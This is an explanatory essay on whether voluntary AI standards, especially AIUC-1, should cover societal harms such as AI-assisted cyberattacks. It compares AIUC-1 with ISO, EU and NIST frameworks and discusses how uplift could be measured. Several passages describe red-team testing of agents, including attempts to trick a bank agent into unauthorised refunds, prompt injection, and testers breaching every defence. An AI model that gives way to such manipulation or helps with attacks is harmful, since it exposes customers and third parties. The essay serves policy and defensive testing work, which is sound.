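# Which societal harms belong in a voluntary AI standard: large-scale cyberattacks and damage to trust in the whole industry

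## Why is it disputed whether an AI standard should cover harm to society?

A voluntary standard is a published set of requirements that no law obliges a company to meet. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products adopt such standards mainly to reassure the organisations that buy from them, so most requirements deal with harm to the buyer, such as leaked data or wrong answers. People disagree about whether a standard should also cover harm to those who neither buy nor sell the product. The main dispute is over the use of AI products to mount cyberattacks on a much larger scale than attackers could manage before.

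The disagreement became public with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published in 2025. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Rune Kvist, who runs AIUC, has said that societal harm was the most controversial part of the standard, and that the company included it for the sake of the whole industry.

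### Standards, audits and certificates

Suppose a software company (the product developer) has made an agent that answers the customers of a bank (the buyer). The agent looks up accounts, explains fees and pays small refunds. The product developer probably did not train the underlying AI model, and pays a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic to use one. Before the agent gets access to any account, the bank's security chief wants to know whether it will reveal one customer's balance to another, invent a refund policy, or give in to somebody who shouts at it. Every seller promises that its agent will not, so the bank learns little from the product developer's promise.

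Rajiv Dattani, who founded AIUC with Kvist and Brandon Wang, explained on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Underwriting Superintelligence*) how a standard and an audit are meant to close this gap. The standard turns best practice into a set of requirements. The audit checks whether a company has met them, because without an audit companies would be vouching for themselves. A body other than the company then certifies that the product or organisation meets the standard.

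AIUC's *Response to Consultation* shows how this works for a refund. AIUC filed it in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The agent should use only approved tools and stay within its transaction limits. The product developer shows the auditor the settings that restrict the tools, the cap on payments and the log of what the agent did. A third-party tester, someone other than the product's maker, then tries to get the agent to pay a refund it should not pay or to open restricted data. A report records what went wrong, what the developer fixed and how the agent did on the retest. The bank decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and stays accountable for what the agent does to its customers. AIUC adds that certification does not guarantee safety.

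External auditors accredited by AIUC assess the evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman, one of the accredited auditors, describes the same division of work. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter. The product developer pays, and Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that a price range from five figures into six, depending on the size of the product, was "broadly correct". He also said that a first round of tests can find failure rates of up to 25 per cent on certain kinds of attack, and that repairs often cut those rates by 90 per cent.

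The product developer pays for the certificate, but its main reader is the bank, which pays nothing for it directly. The certificate's value therefore depends on what the bank wants to find in it. This is fairly ordinary in software security, but it matters for the dispute because a requirement that no buyer cares about still costs the developer money.

### AIUC and its plan

The founders came from AI laboratories and insurance. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that Kvist had joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire, that Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business, and that Dattani had led insurance work at the consultancy McKinsey before becoming chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Neely (2026), in *AIUC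 $40m*, reported that it had raised $40 million by September 2026.

Its starting point was that large companies feel pressure to use AI agents but hesitate. AIUC told Insurance Journal (2025) that these companies feared harm to customers, lost revenue, trouble with regulators and damage to their reputation. In an interview with the law firm Orrick, *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), Kvist described the remedy as a certificate and an insurance product that create confidence between the companies selling agents and their customers. John Bautista, a partner at Orrick, had helped to create the standard.

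To find out what the standard should contain, AIUC met more than 500 people at organisations that deploy such systems, including security chiefs and general counsels in banking and health care. Kvist says their answers were unsurprising. They worried about data leaking at a new scale, incorrect medical advice, discrimination against applicants, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions to the agent into the text it reads.

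AIUC arranged the resulting requirements in six domains:

- data and privacy, which for the bank includes keeping customers' records apart
- security, meaning the agent's resistance to attack and to access by the wrong people
- safety, which concerns harmful or out-of-scope answers
- reliability, which covers invented facts and the misuse of tools
- accountability, including plans for failures and a log of the agent's actions
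- society.

The first five domains concern the bank and its customers fairly directly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the society domain as guardrails against cyber exploitation, system misuse and threats to national security. A guardrail is a technical or organisational measure that blocks or detects harmful use.

Insurance is the third part of the plan, after the standard and the audit. Insurers can use the standard's criteria and the audit's findings to tell good risks from bad ones, and a product developer who does well could pay a lower premium. Kvist's model is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. By his account, the company's interest in fewer fires led to building codes and inspections. AIUC has since issued what TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026)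 calls the first policy for an AI agent. It insured ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, against losses that a buyer would recognise as its own, namely data leakage and financial loss from hallucinations (things the agent makes up).

The certificate is also gaining influence outside start-ups. Kvist has compared it to SOC 2, the security report that American software companies routinely show to corporate customers. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported in October that the American accountants' body, which created SOC 2, had joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. As more buyers ask for such certificates, what they cover matters more.

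### What Kvist said about societal harm

In November 2025 Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution and an investor in AIUC, asked Kvist where the people he had consulted disagreed. Kvist answered that most topics had been "remarkably uncontroversial". One reason was that much of the standard concerns disclosure and leaves the judgement to the buyer. A hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks, and each can read the same report and decide for itself.

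He placed the "frontier" of controversy at societal harms. His example was a check on whether a product enables people to mount cyberattacks on a much larger scale than before. He said that a particular company deploying the product may not be thinking about such a check, and that it "might seem a little bit overkill". AIUC therefore had to make some judgement calls about what would best serve adoption across the industry, not just the single buyer. To explain why, he pointed to nuclear power, where "one incident can kind of chill a whole industry". He added that the check had to be pragmatic, since nobody should spend large sums finding out whether some random coding tool will bring down an industry.

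Kvist didn't name anyone who had objected or say how many had, so his answer is stronger evidence of what AIUC decided and why than of how many buyers objected.

### The argument for including it

Kvist's answer is short and runs several claims together. Spelled out, the argument needs five of them:

1. Products that seek a certificate can contribute to large cyberattacks.
2. A serious incident at one company hurts other companies in the industry.
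3. Each company, left to itself, does too little to prevent such incidents.
4. A voluntary standard can make companies do more.
5. The check costs little enough to be worth requiring.

The claim about contribution is easiest to picture with a coding agent, since a tool that writes and runs software for a bank's engineers might do the same for a thief. It is harder to picture with the bank's customer service agent, but that agent may also be built on a general-purpose model that can write code, and someone might prompt it to do so.

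An incident at one company can harm others in its industry, an effect called a spillover. Kvist made a stronger version of this claim in *What Will You Build For*, a written interview from Cosmos Institute. He said that nuclear power's promise had "died for a generation" after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and that if AI causes major harm, "courts and voters will shut AI progress down". On this view, even a company that has had no incidents has a stake in how carefully its competitors work.

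Some argue that companies do too little by themselves to prevent harm because other people suffer much of it. If criminals use a product to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, though they had no part in the sale. Economists call this an externality. The product's developer may lose customers and face a lawsuit, but much of the damage falls on others, including rival developers who did nothing wrong. Kvist's example of Philadelphia is similar because the entire city might burn down, so no single householder carried the whole risk of a fire.

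A standard could change this if buyers already demand the certificate for their own reasons. The bank asks for it because it fears data leaks, but to get it the developer must meet every requirement, including the one about cyberattacks. Competitors must do the same to sell to banks that ask for the certificate, so being careful doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage. AIUC also expects insurance to give it a financial reason to keep the requirements strict.

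On cost, Kvist says the check can be done pragmatically. He told The Cognitive Revolution that good audits will get cheaper as AI does, but conceded that there will probably be more ways to attack a system.

One of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Somebody may accept that an AI product could help with a large attack, and that the attack would harm the whole industry, but doubt that a certificate would prevent it, because attackers might switch to a product whose maker never applied for one.

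### The case against

Part of the case against covering societal harm comes from Kvist's own description of AIUC's goal, which was to collect the concerns that slow the adoption of AI agents and answer them in one framework. If a buyer isn't worried about large-scale cyberattacks, they aren't slowing that buyer's adoption of agents, and the goal gives little reason to include them in the standard. A bank that wants to know whether an agent will leak its data gains little from learning that the agent also refuses to help a stranger break into another network.

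Another reason for the dispute is the expense to developers. Dattani said that AIUC's largest customer, with thousands of employees, needed only a handful of hours of engineering or security work to get through the process. The smallest had two or three employees when AIUC began working with it and needed much more help. Each further requirement weighs most on small companies like this one. Even the certificate as a whole got a mixed reaction from founders in the week of the launch, as *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reports.

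A sceptic may also doubt that the check would measure anything. The ability to write attack code comes mostly from the underlying model, which the product developer did not train and often cannot inspect. AIUC-1 itself relies here mainly on the model developer's test results, so a certificate for the bank's agent may add little to them. Guardrail tests also have limits. Labenz cited research in which human testers got past every defence they tried, and Kvist agreed that every system can be breached with enough effort, so deciding when to stop testing is a judgement call. A pass might therefore reassure people more than it should. AIUC, which itself works in assurance, similarly warns that relying on a few providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

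The remaining objection is that protecting the public from cyberattacks is a job for legislatures and courts. They can bind every company, including those that never apply for a certificate, and they answer to the people at risk. AIUC consulted the organisations that deploy agents, but an attack can also harm people who are not customers of any of the parties, such as a patient in a hospital that attackers shut down. Many who favour private oversight would still have government set the aims. In the leading proposals, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state sets the safety outcomes and licenses private bodies to certify developers against them. Kvist replied, in his interview with Goldman, that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already walking back their voluntary safety commitments, which left room for something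 in between.

Some critics dispute the nuclear comparison. A reader who commented on the Cosmos Institute interview asked where courts and voters would shut AI down when, in the reader's view, the American government was doing all it could to weaken legislation. The reader added that hospitals were already using AI at scale without the assurance Kvist thought they would wait for.

### Cyber misuse and loss of trust

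In one answer, Kvist moved within a few sentences from cyberattacks to a chilling effect on an industry. These are different kinds of harm, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one.

A particular product may contribute to cyber misuse, and a tester can look for this by asking the agent for working attack code, trying to get round its refusals, and comparing the results before and after the developer adds a guardrail. The results may not show much about real attacks.

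Any serious incident may cause a loss of trust in the industry. Whether it does depends on how journalists, buyers, courts and politicians react, and prompting an agent cannot reveal that in advance. A standard can require companies to take measures against incidents that might damage AI's reputation, but it could not sensibly require them not to damage that reputation.

Large-scale cyberattacks and damage to trust in the AI industry can each occur without the other. If a bank's AI agent published the account details of a million customers, the news might frighten other banks away from AI agents, even though nobody had used the product to attack anyone. Criminals might also use a coding agent to attack dozens of hospitals, and if investigators never traced the tool, the attacks would not damage trust in the industry.

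The worry about trust therefore supports a check for cyber misuse no more than it supports the requirements on data leaks and false answers, which buyers wanted anyway. It gives a special reason for the cyber check only if a large AI-assisted attack is among the incidents most likely to turn the public against the whole industry. Someone who thinks a standard should protect the hospitals for their own sake needs neither that claim nor the nuclear comparison, but does have to explain why a certificate that developers pay for and banks read should be used to protect them.

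## What do voluntary AI standards now require on societal harm?

Two of AIUC-1's 49 requirements deal with societal harm, one with cyberattacks and the other with catastrophic misuse, such as help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both require the product developer to have guardrails, but neither requires a third party to test them. Most other voluntary AI standards deal instead with related problems, such as attacks on the AI system itself or how a company manages its risks. A draft from the American standards institute and a European code of practice cover cyber misuse in more detail, and both assign most of the work to model developers.

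### The two requirements in AIUC-1

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* restates each requirement in the January 2026 version of the standard. F001, "Prevent AI cyber misuse", requires product developers to have guardrails that detect and prevent the use of their systems for cyberattacks or for exploiting software weaknesses. F002, "Prevent catastrophic misuse", requires the same for catastrophic uses, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. LatticeFlow justifies both requirements by citing the danger to individuals, critical infrastructure, national security and the stability of society.

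AIUC labels some requirements mandatory and others, including some on security, optional. Aguardic, which sells software for meeting the standard, lists both F001 and F002 as mandatory in its guide *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026). Some requirements can still be left out of an audit because of the agent's design. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, an internal agent with little access to data has fewer requirements to meet than a customer service agent that handles sensitive records. The developer and its auditor settle the list through a questionnaire.

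AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The update at the start of 2026 cut active requirements from 51 to 49 by merging two in the accountability domain. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that the same update changed dozens of others and added a large group for voice agents. The society domain still had two requirements afterwards.

F001 differs somewhat from the check on large-scale cyberattacks that Kvist described. It sets no minimum scale, so it covers help with stealing one password as well as help with attacking a power grid. It requires the developer to have a guardrail, however large or small the danger, but not to find out how much its product would help an attacker. This keeps compliance costs low, but a certificate holder may not know whether its product was dangerous in the first place.

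The society domain also covers a narrow range of harms. Both of its requirements concern misuse, where somebody deliberately uses the product to hurt others. If the bank's agent damaged a stranger's computer by mistake, the relevant requirements would be those in the security and reliability domains that restrict unauthorised actions and unsafe tool calls. The safety domain covers biased answers. No requirement specifically addresses unemployment or election manipulation.

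Companies that work with the standard describe this domain differently. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, says it covers biased decisions, unequal effects on different groups and risks that spread through an agent's connections to other systems. LatticeFlow, CompliancePoint, Aguardic and the auditor Schellman all say it is about misuse, so Mindgard's account is probably mistaken. A buyer who relied on that account would expect this part of the certificate to cover discrimination, when it deals with hacking and weapons.

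In LatticeFlow's version, trust in AI is one of the reasons for the reliability domain, since false answers and unauthorised tool calls can undermine that trust. The reasons for the society domain do not mention trust.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC also focuses more on customers and markets than on outsiders. It proposes that firms classify AI incidents by their consequences, and lists customer harm, financial loss, data exposure, service disruption, regulatory breach, market impact and avoided harm. It includes malicious use as a cause of incidents, but an attack on a hospital with no connection to the firm would not clearly fit any of the listed consequences. AIUC was writing for financial regulators, which probably explains most of this emphasis.

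### Implementing guardrails or documenting them

Two summaries of F001 and F002 differ on whether a developer must both implement and document guardrails. CompliancePoint writes that the developer must "implement or document guardrails", while LatticeFlow says the developer must ensure guardrails are "implemented and documented". Under the "or" wording, a developer might pass by describing guardrails that another company built, while the "and" wording requires working guardrails and a record of them.

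"Or" is probably closer to AIUC's own text. myctrl.tools' *Establish AI acceptable use policy* and CompliancePoint both give a different requirement, E010, as "establish and implement an AI acceptable use policy". LatticeFlow's version adds that the developer must document the policy and define permitted and prohibited uses. LatticeFlow seems to expand the requirements when restating them, so its "and" may also be an expansion.

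The "or" also fits the evidence Aguardic lists. Two items, F001.1 and F002.1, call for documents from the model developer about its cyber and CBRN testing. Aguardic notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish safety evaluations, and describes collecting them as "manual but straightforward". The company that built the bank's agent on an Anthropic model would download Anthropic's report on that model and give it to the auditor. A company whose model developer publishes little would find it harder to get such documents. In both cases, the document describes the model before the product developer connected it to tools and gave it instructions.

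A product developer can also build its own guardrails. Aguardic counts F001 and F002 among 23 requirements that software can enforce continuously, for these two by blocking requests for malware, help planning attacks and CBRN-related content. Aguardic sells such software, so it has an interest in a high count, though filters of this kind are common.

Aguardic sorts the evidence an auditor would see for the whole standard into technical settings, legal policies, records of working practices and reports from outside testers. A piece of evidence can be modest, as the copy of E010 on myctrl.tools shows. The developer supplies a policy that lists prohibited uses, such as attempts to get round the agent's safeguards or to generate harmful content. It also supplies screenshots of the code or settings that detect violations and of the message a user sees after breaking the rules. Regular reviews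 of how well the enforcement works are optional supplemental evidence.

E010 is mandatory and comes up for review every twelve months. A developer that has met it may need to do little more for F001 than extend the same filter to requests for attack code and attach the model developer's report. That supports Kvist's claim that the check can be cheap. But the auditor may then be looking at a picture of the filter, when a record of someone trying to get past it would be more useful evidence.

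### A harm in scope without a test of its own

For many risks, AIUC-1 has one requirement to prevent the harm and another to have a third party test the result. The table lists the main pairs, using LatticeFlow's numbering.

| Risk | Requirement to prevent it | Requirement for a third-party test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and other hostile input | B002, B005 | B001 |
| Harmful outputs, such as offensive content or high-risk advice | C003 | C010 |
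| Answers outside the agent's job | C004 | C011 |
| Other high-risk outputs that the organisation defines | C005 | C012 |
| Invented facts | D001 | D002 |
| Unsafe tool calls | D003 | D004 |
| Leaks of personal data | A006 | None |
| Cyber misuse | F001 | None |
| Catastrophic misuse | F002 | None |

LatticeFlow and CompliancePoint agree that the tests of outputs, invented facts and tool calls must take place at least every three months. Aguardic puts the test against hostile input on the same schedule and describes the six tests as the most expensive part of meeting the standard. Mindgard says that a developer cannot satisfy the security, safety and reliability domains with documents alone, but doesn't include society in that list.

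A certificate can therefore cover a harm that nobody has to test for. Suppose the bank's security chief reads that an agent meets all the requirements on invented facts and on cyber misuse. An outside tester has recently tried to make the agent invent facts, but for cyber misuse an auditor has seen evidence that guardrails exist. A buyer who sees one certificate for both may not notice that they have different levels of assurance.

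AIUC's testers may well ask some certified agents for attack code, even though the standard has no separate testing requirement for cyber misuse. It has none for leaks of personal data either, yet Schellman lists data leakage among the risks that AIUC's technical tests cover. Schellman also lists invented facts, prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs, and says the tests are not limited to these. But based on the available descriptions, a developer that passed an audit without a cyber misuse test would still have met the standard.

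Cyber misuse could also enter the tests through other requirements. A developer has to draw up its own list of high-risk outputs, and C012 requires a third party to test the additional risks on it. If the list includes working attack code, the test every three months would have to cover it. But the developer chooses what to list, and the developers most likely to include attack code are those already worried about it. B001 may also help, because a tester who gets round an agent's safeguards to extract a customer's details has found a weakness that someone else could use to obtain malware. That result shows that the safeguards failed, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent could write working malware.

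One likely reason for the gap is that the test is difficult. Anyone can see that an agent has insulted a customer, but judging whether a piece of attack code works takes an expert and a safe place to run it. Judging whether the code adds to what attackers could already do is harder still. Requiring a poor test every three months might cost developers money without giving buyers any information. AIUC could still show on the certificate which requirements are checked through tests and which through documents, at almost no cost.

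### Security standards that protect the AI system

Several documents with "cybersecurity" in their titles are about attacks on AI systems and have little to do with attacks that use AI. In January 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code with thirteen principles. It explains that companies in the AI supply chain need to know which baseline requirements to implement to protect their systems. The European standards body ETSI then based a technical specification on the code.

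DSIT consulted on the code between May and August 2024, and 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the proposal. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. People who respond to a government consultation on AI security are not a random sample, but the result resembles Kvist's experience with most of AIUC-1. Sellers and buyers both gain when nobody can break into an agent, so neither has much reason to object.

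The British code is about preventing attacks on AI systems, such as a criminal tampering with the data that trains the bank's agent or hijacking the agent to read other people's accounts. Better security will not necessarily help if a customer asks the agent to write ransomware for use against a hospital, because nobody has attacked the agent. The two problems overlap when an attacker takes over an agent and uses its access to reach other organisations. A standard that protects the bank then also protects those organisations, but only from attacks that pass through the bank.

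*prEN 18282*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), takes the same approach to systems that EU law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including attempts to manipulate a system's training.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is broader, with controls in 18 domains. Its threat categories include poisoned training data, model theft and denial of service, all of which mainly endanger the AI service and the people who rely on it. The matrix is more useful here for how it divides responsibility. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build applications on models, roughly equivalent to AIUC-1's product developers. These companies are accountable for controls within their own infrastructure and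 the services they offer. The bank's supplier would therefore be accountable for its agent, but not for the training of the underlying model.

### Standards for how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the whole organisation. An outside auditor can certify that a company has a proper system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, points out that the certificate covers this system and not the behaviour of an agent. Schellman, which audits against both standards, considers them complementary and suggests that a company start with whichever fits the work it has already done.

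As written, ISO/IEC 42001 covers more societal harms than AIUC-1 does. It requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, through foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The assessment could cover discrimination, pollution, election interference or cyberattacks. The organisation decides which of these matter for a given system and what to do about them.

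The developer of the bank's agent might therefore conclude in its assessment that criminals are unlikely to use a customer service agent for hacking, and that no further measures are necessary. An auditor would check that the developer had carried out and recorded the assessment properly. If the reasoning was sensible, the developer could keep its certificate without any guardrail against cyber misuse, though AIUC-1 would still require evidence of one. The international standard has the wider scope, but AIUC-1 gives the developer less freedom to decide that it needn't address a particular harm.

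ISO/IEC 42005, which followed in 2025, explains how to carry out an AI system impact assessment. It is guidance, so companies can't be certified against it, but it gives them a method for considering people who neither buy nor sell the system. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also gives guidance on managing risk and, as Zeltser notes, has no direct path to certification.

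### A benchmark with a grade

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a model's answers rather than how the company behind it operates. The first full version, released in December 2024, covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and weapons that kill indiscriminately. MLCommons gives a system 12,000 hidden prompts, and automated evaluators judge whether each answer breaks the rules for its category. The system then gets one of five grades, from poor to excellent, based on how often its answers break the rules compared with those of reference models.

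For CBRN weapons, this gives buyers a measured result they can compare across systems, which F002 does not. It is much less useful for cyberattacks. Hacking has no category of its own and falls under nonviolent crime. The benchmark also uses single questions and answers, whereas an agent attacking a network would work through many steps, run code and adjust to what it finds. A good grade shows that a model usually refuses harmful requests, but it doesn't show that a product built on the model can't help with a serious attack.

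### The European criteria for a systemic risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, sets out the fullest criteria for deciding which societal harms count. Signing is optional, but the code helps signatories meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and a model developer that refuses to sign must meet them another way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is less voluntary than AIUC-1, which a company can ignore without legal consequence.

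Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The risk must significantly affect the European market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build with it.

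Under the code, signatories also consider features that make a risk more likely to qualify: whether it grows with the model's capabilities or number of users, how fast it could develop, whether it might set off further harms, how hard the damage would be to reverse, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of harm. Regardless of these features, every signatory with a model in this class must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and cyber offence. Cyber offence means enabling large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them possible for less skilled people or by automating the search for weaknesses in software.

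That is much closer to Kvist's example than F001 is. The code covers large-scale attacks and requires signatories to estimate the risk and put up barriers against it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a signatory must compare each risk with tiers it has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin, before going further with development or release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must act at once, for example by filtering, training the model to refuse, opening access in phases or adding safeguards to the tools that others build on the model. It must submit a safety and security report on the model before release and update it as risks change. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, with exceptions for models similar to ones already known to be safe and for companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't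 find one.

Damage to trust in the industry doesn't meet the criteria by itself. If the bank's agent leaked a million customers' details because somebody had set its permissions badly, alarm among other banks could have a large effect on the European market. But the same could happen with a small, old model, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The European code would leave this incident to other rules, although it is the kind of event that worries Kvist.

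The code matters indirectly for AIUC-1, because product developers depend on what model developers tell them. *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the text of the code's commitments, commits signatories to giving relevant documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. But signatories send the full safety report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models, and publish a summary where necessary. For F001, the developer of the bank's agent would probably still rely on whatever the model developer chose to publish.

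### NIST's draft on misuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on the deliberate misuse of foundation models, the general-purpose models that most AI products are built on. It published a first draft of the guidance, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The document gives advice on anticipating misuse before development, measuring the risk, deciding whether to release the model, and responding to misuse afterwards. The second draft added appendices that apply this advice to cyber misuse and to chemical and biological misuse.

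In its first draft, NIST listed the misuse it had in mind: the development of CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks, deception and obfuscation, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. In the second draft, NIST dropped deception and obfuscation from the list and changed the last item to harmful or dangerous content, with the sexual images as examples, which leaves some room for other material. Both drafts leave out harm that involves no deliberate wrongdoer, such as discrimination by a hiring system or an accident at a power station.

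The second draft also weakens the case for the kind of evidence AIUC-1 accepts. In it, NIST says that the risk of misuse depends only partly on the model, and also on attackers' motives and resources, how companies build the model into applications, and society's defences. If that is right, a model developer's test report can't show how dangerous a particular product is. A coding agent that can run the code it writes might be more dangerous than the bank's agent, which can only look up accounts, even if both are built on the same model.

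The table compares the documents by the harm they cover, who has to act and what counts as proof.

| Document | Harm covered | Who must act | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, society domain | Use of the product for cyberattacks or catastrophic misuse | Product developer | Evidence of guardrails and the model developer's test documents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effects on individuals, groups and societies, as the organisation assesses them | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Audit of the management system |
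| ISO/IEC 42005 | The same effects | The same organisations | None, since it is guidance |
| British code and ETSI specification | Attacks on AI systems | Mainly developers and operators of AI systems | Evidence of secure design and operation |
| AI Controls Matrix | Mainly dangers to the AI service and its users | Each company in the supply chain, for its own part | Self-assessment or outside audit |
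| AILuminate | Harmful answers in twelve categories | Whoever submits a system | Grade from a benchmark |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, including large cyberattacks | Developers of the most capable models | Risk assessment, evaluations and a report to the AI Office |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security | Mainly model developers | Evaluations and records, with no certificate |

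Three of these documents, AIUC-1, the EU code and NIST's draft, address cyber misuse explicitly and as a separate topic. Only AIUC-1 puts the duty mainly on the product developer, and it also requires the least proof, partly because a start-up with three employees can't employ a team to measure how much a model helps attackers, as a company that trains frontier models can.

People who commented on NIST's draft wanted to change both its scope and its demands. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, thought the scope was too narrow. The second draft did little to address that concern, since it still concentrates on misuse that threatens public safety or national security. There is a practical case for NIST's choice, because advice on how to stop a weapons maker has little in common with advice on how to find bias in a hiring system. But a reader could easily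 mistake a document on "misuse risk" for a full account of what AI might do to society.

GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, wanted NIST to discuss thresholds more broadly and to include capability thresholds, which tie particular safeguards to what a model can do. It also proposed two demanding measures only for developers of the most capable models. These developers would adopt a safety framework, which is a policy for keeping risks at an acceptable level. Before releasing a system, they would also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular setting.

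GovAI's approach is a sensible way to keep requirements proportionate, and AIUC-1 has no close equivalent. F001 sets the same requirement for a customer service agent and a powerful coding agent, so AIUC has to keep it light enough for the first, which may make it too light for the second. AIUC could borrow GovAI's approach by asking for a third-party test of cyber misuse only for agents that can write and run code.

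GovAI also asked NIST to recommend how monitoring after release should account for AI agents. Monitoring agents would be hard for a model developer to do alone. The company that built the bank's agent decides which tools it may use and, under AIUC-1, keeps the log of its actions, so signs of an attack might show up there before they reached the model developer.

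## How can a test tell whether a product adds to the total of cyberattacks?

No test can directly measure how much a product adds to the total of cyberattacks, because the total depends partly on how many people decide to attack. Testers can instead measure how often an AI model breaks into a simulated network, how much better people do with AI than without it, and how often a product's guardrails stop a harmful request. Experts have to estimate the rest, and their estimates vary most for quantities such as the number of attackers.

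### Aggregate and marginal uplift

The harm to expect from cyberattacks in a year depends on four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Aggregate cyberattack uplift is the expected harm from cyberattacks with AI minus the expected harm without it, counting every attacker and every AI product. Marginal uplift is the part of this difference that would disappear if one product left the market and attackers switched to the next best tool.

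The figures in this example are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI, but without this product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 900 | 812 |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $45 million | $40.6 million |

AI raises expected harm from $10 million to $45 million, so the aggregate uplift is $35 million. Harm rises 4.5-fold because there are 50% more attackers, each makes twice as many attempts, and the success rate rises by 50% (1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5). A tester who measured only the success rate would expect harm of $15 million and miss most of the increase.

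If this product disappears and attackers turn to a rival, harm falls to $40.6 million. The product's marginal uplift is therefore $4.4 million, about an eighth of the $35 million aggregate. Because the rival is nearly as good, withdrawing one product prevents little harm. But if every developer measured its own product this way, each could correctly report a small marginal uplift while their products together caused the whole $35 million.

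The averages in the table can also hide which attackers benefit. A success rate of 3 per cent might mean that 1,000 experienced attackers succeed 4 per cent of the time and 500 newcomers succeed 1 per cent. A test on only one group would miss either the newcomers, who are a third of the attackers, or the experienced attackers, who do most of the damage.

Researchers often use "marginal" in another sense. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it for what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do with conventional tools, such as a search engine. This compares AI with no AI, so it does not show what would happen if one product disappeared while its rivals stayed.

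### Benchmarks and simulated networks

Benchmarks and simulated networks mainly measure the chance of success. In the simplest tests, a model proves it has solved the problem by finding a string of text hidden inside a deliberately vulnerable system. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

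The AI Security Institute also converts such scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It put the horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, at 16 minutes. The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

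In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That change raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than the faster trend predicted, and the newest models are starting to exceed what the tests can measure. This is a particular problem for measuring marginal uplift, because when a product and its closest rival both solve almost every task, their scores no longer show which would help an attacker more.

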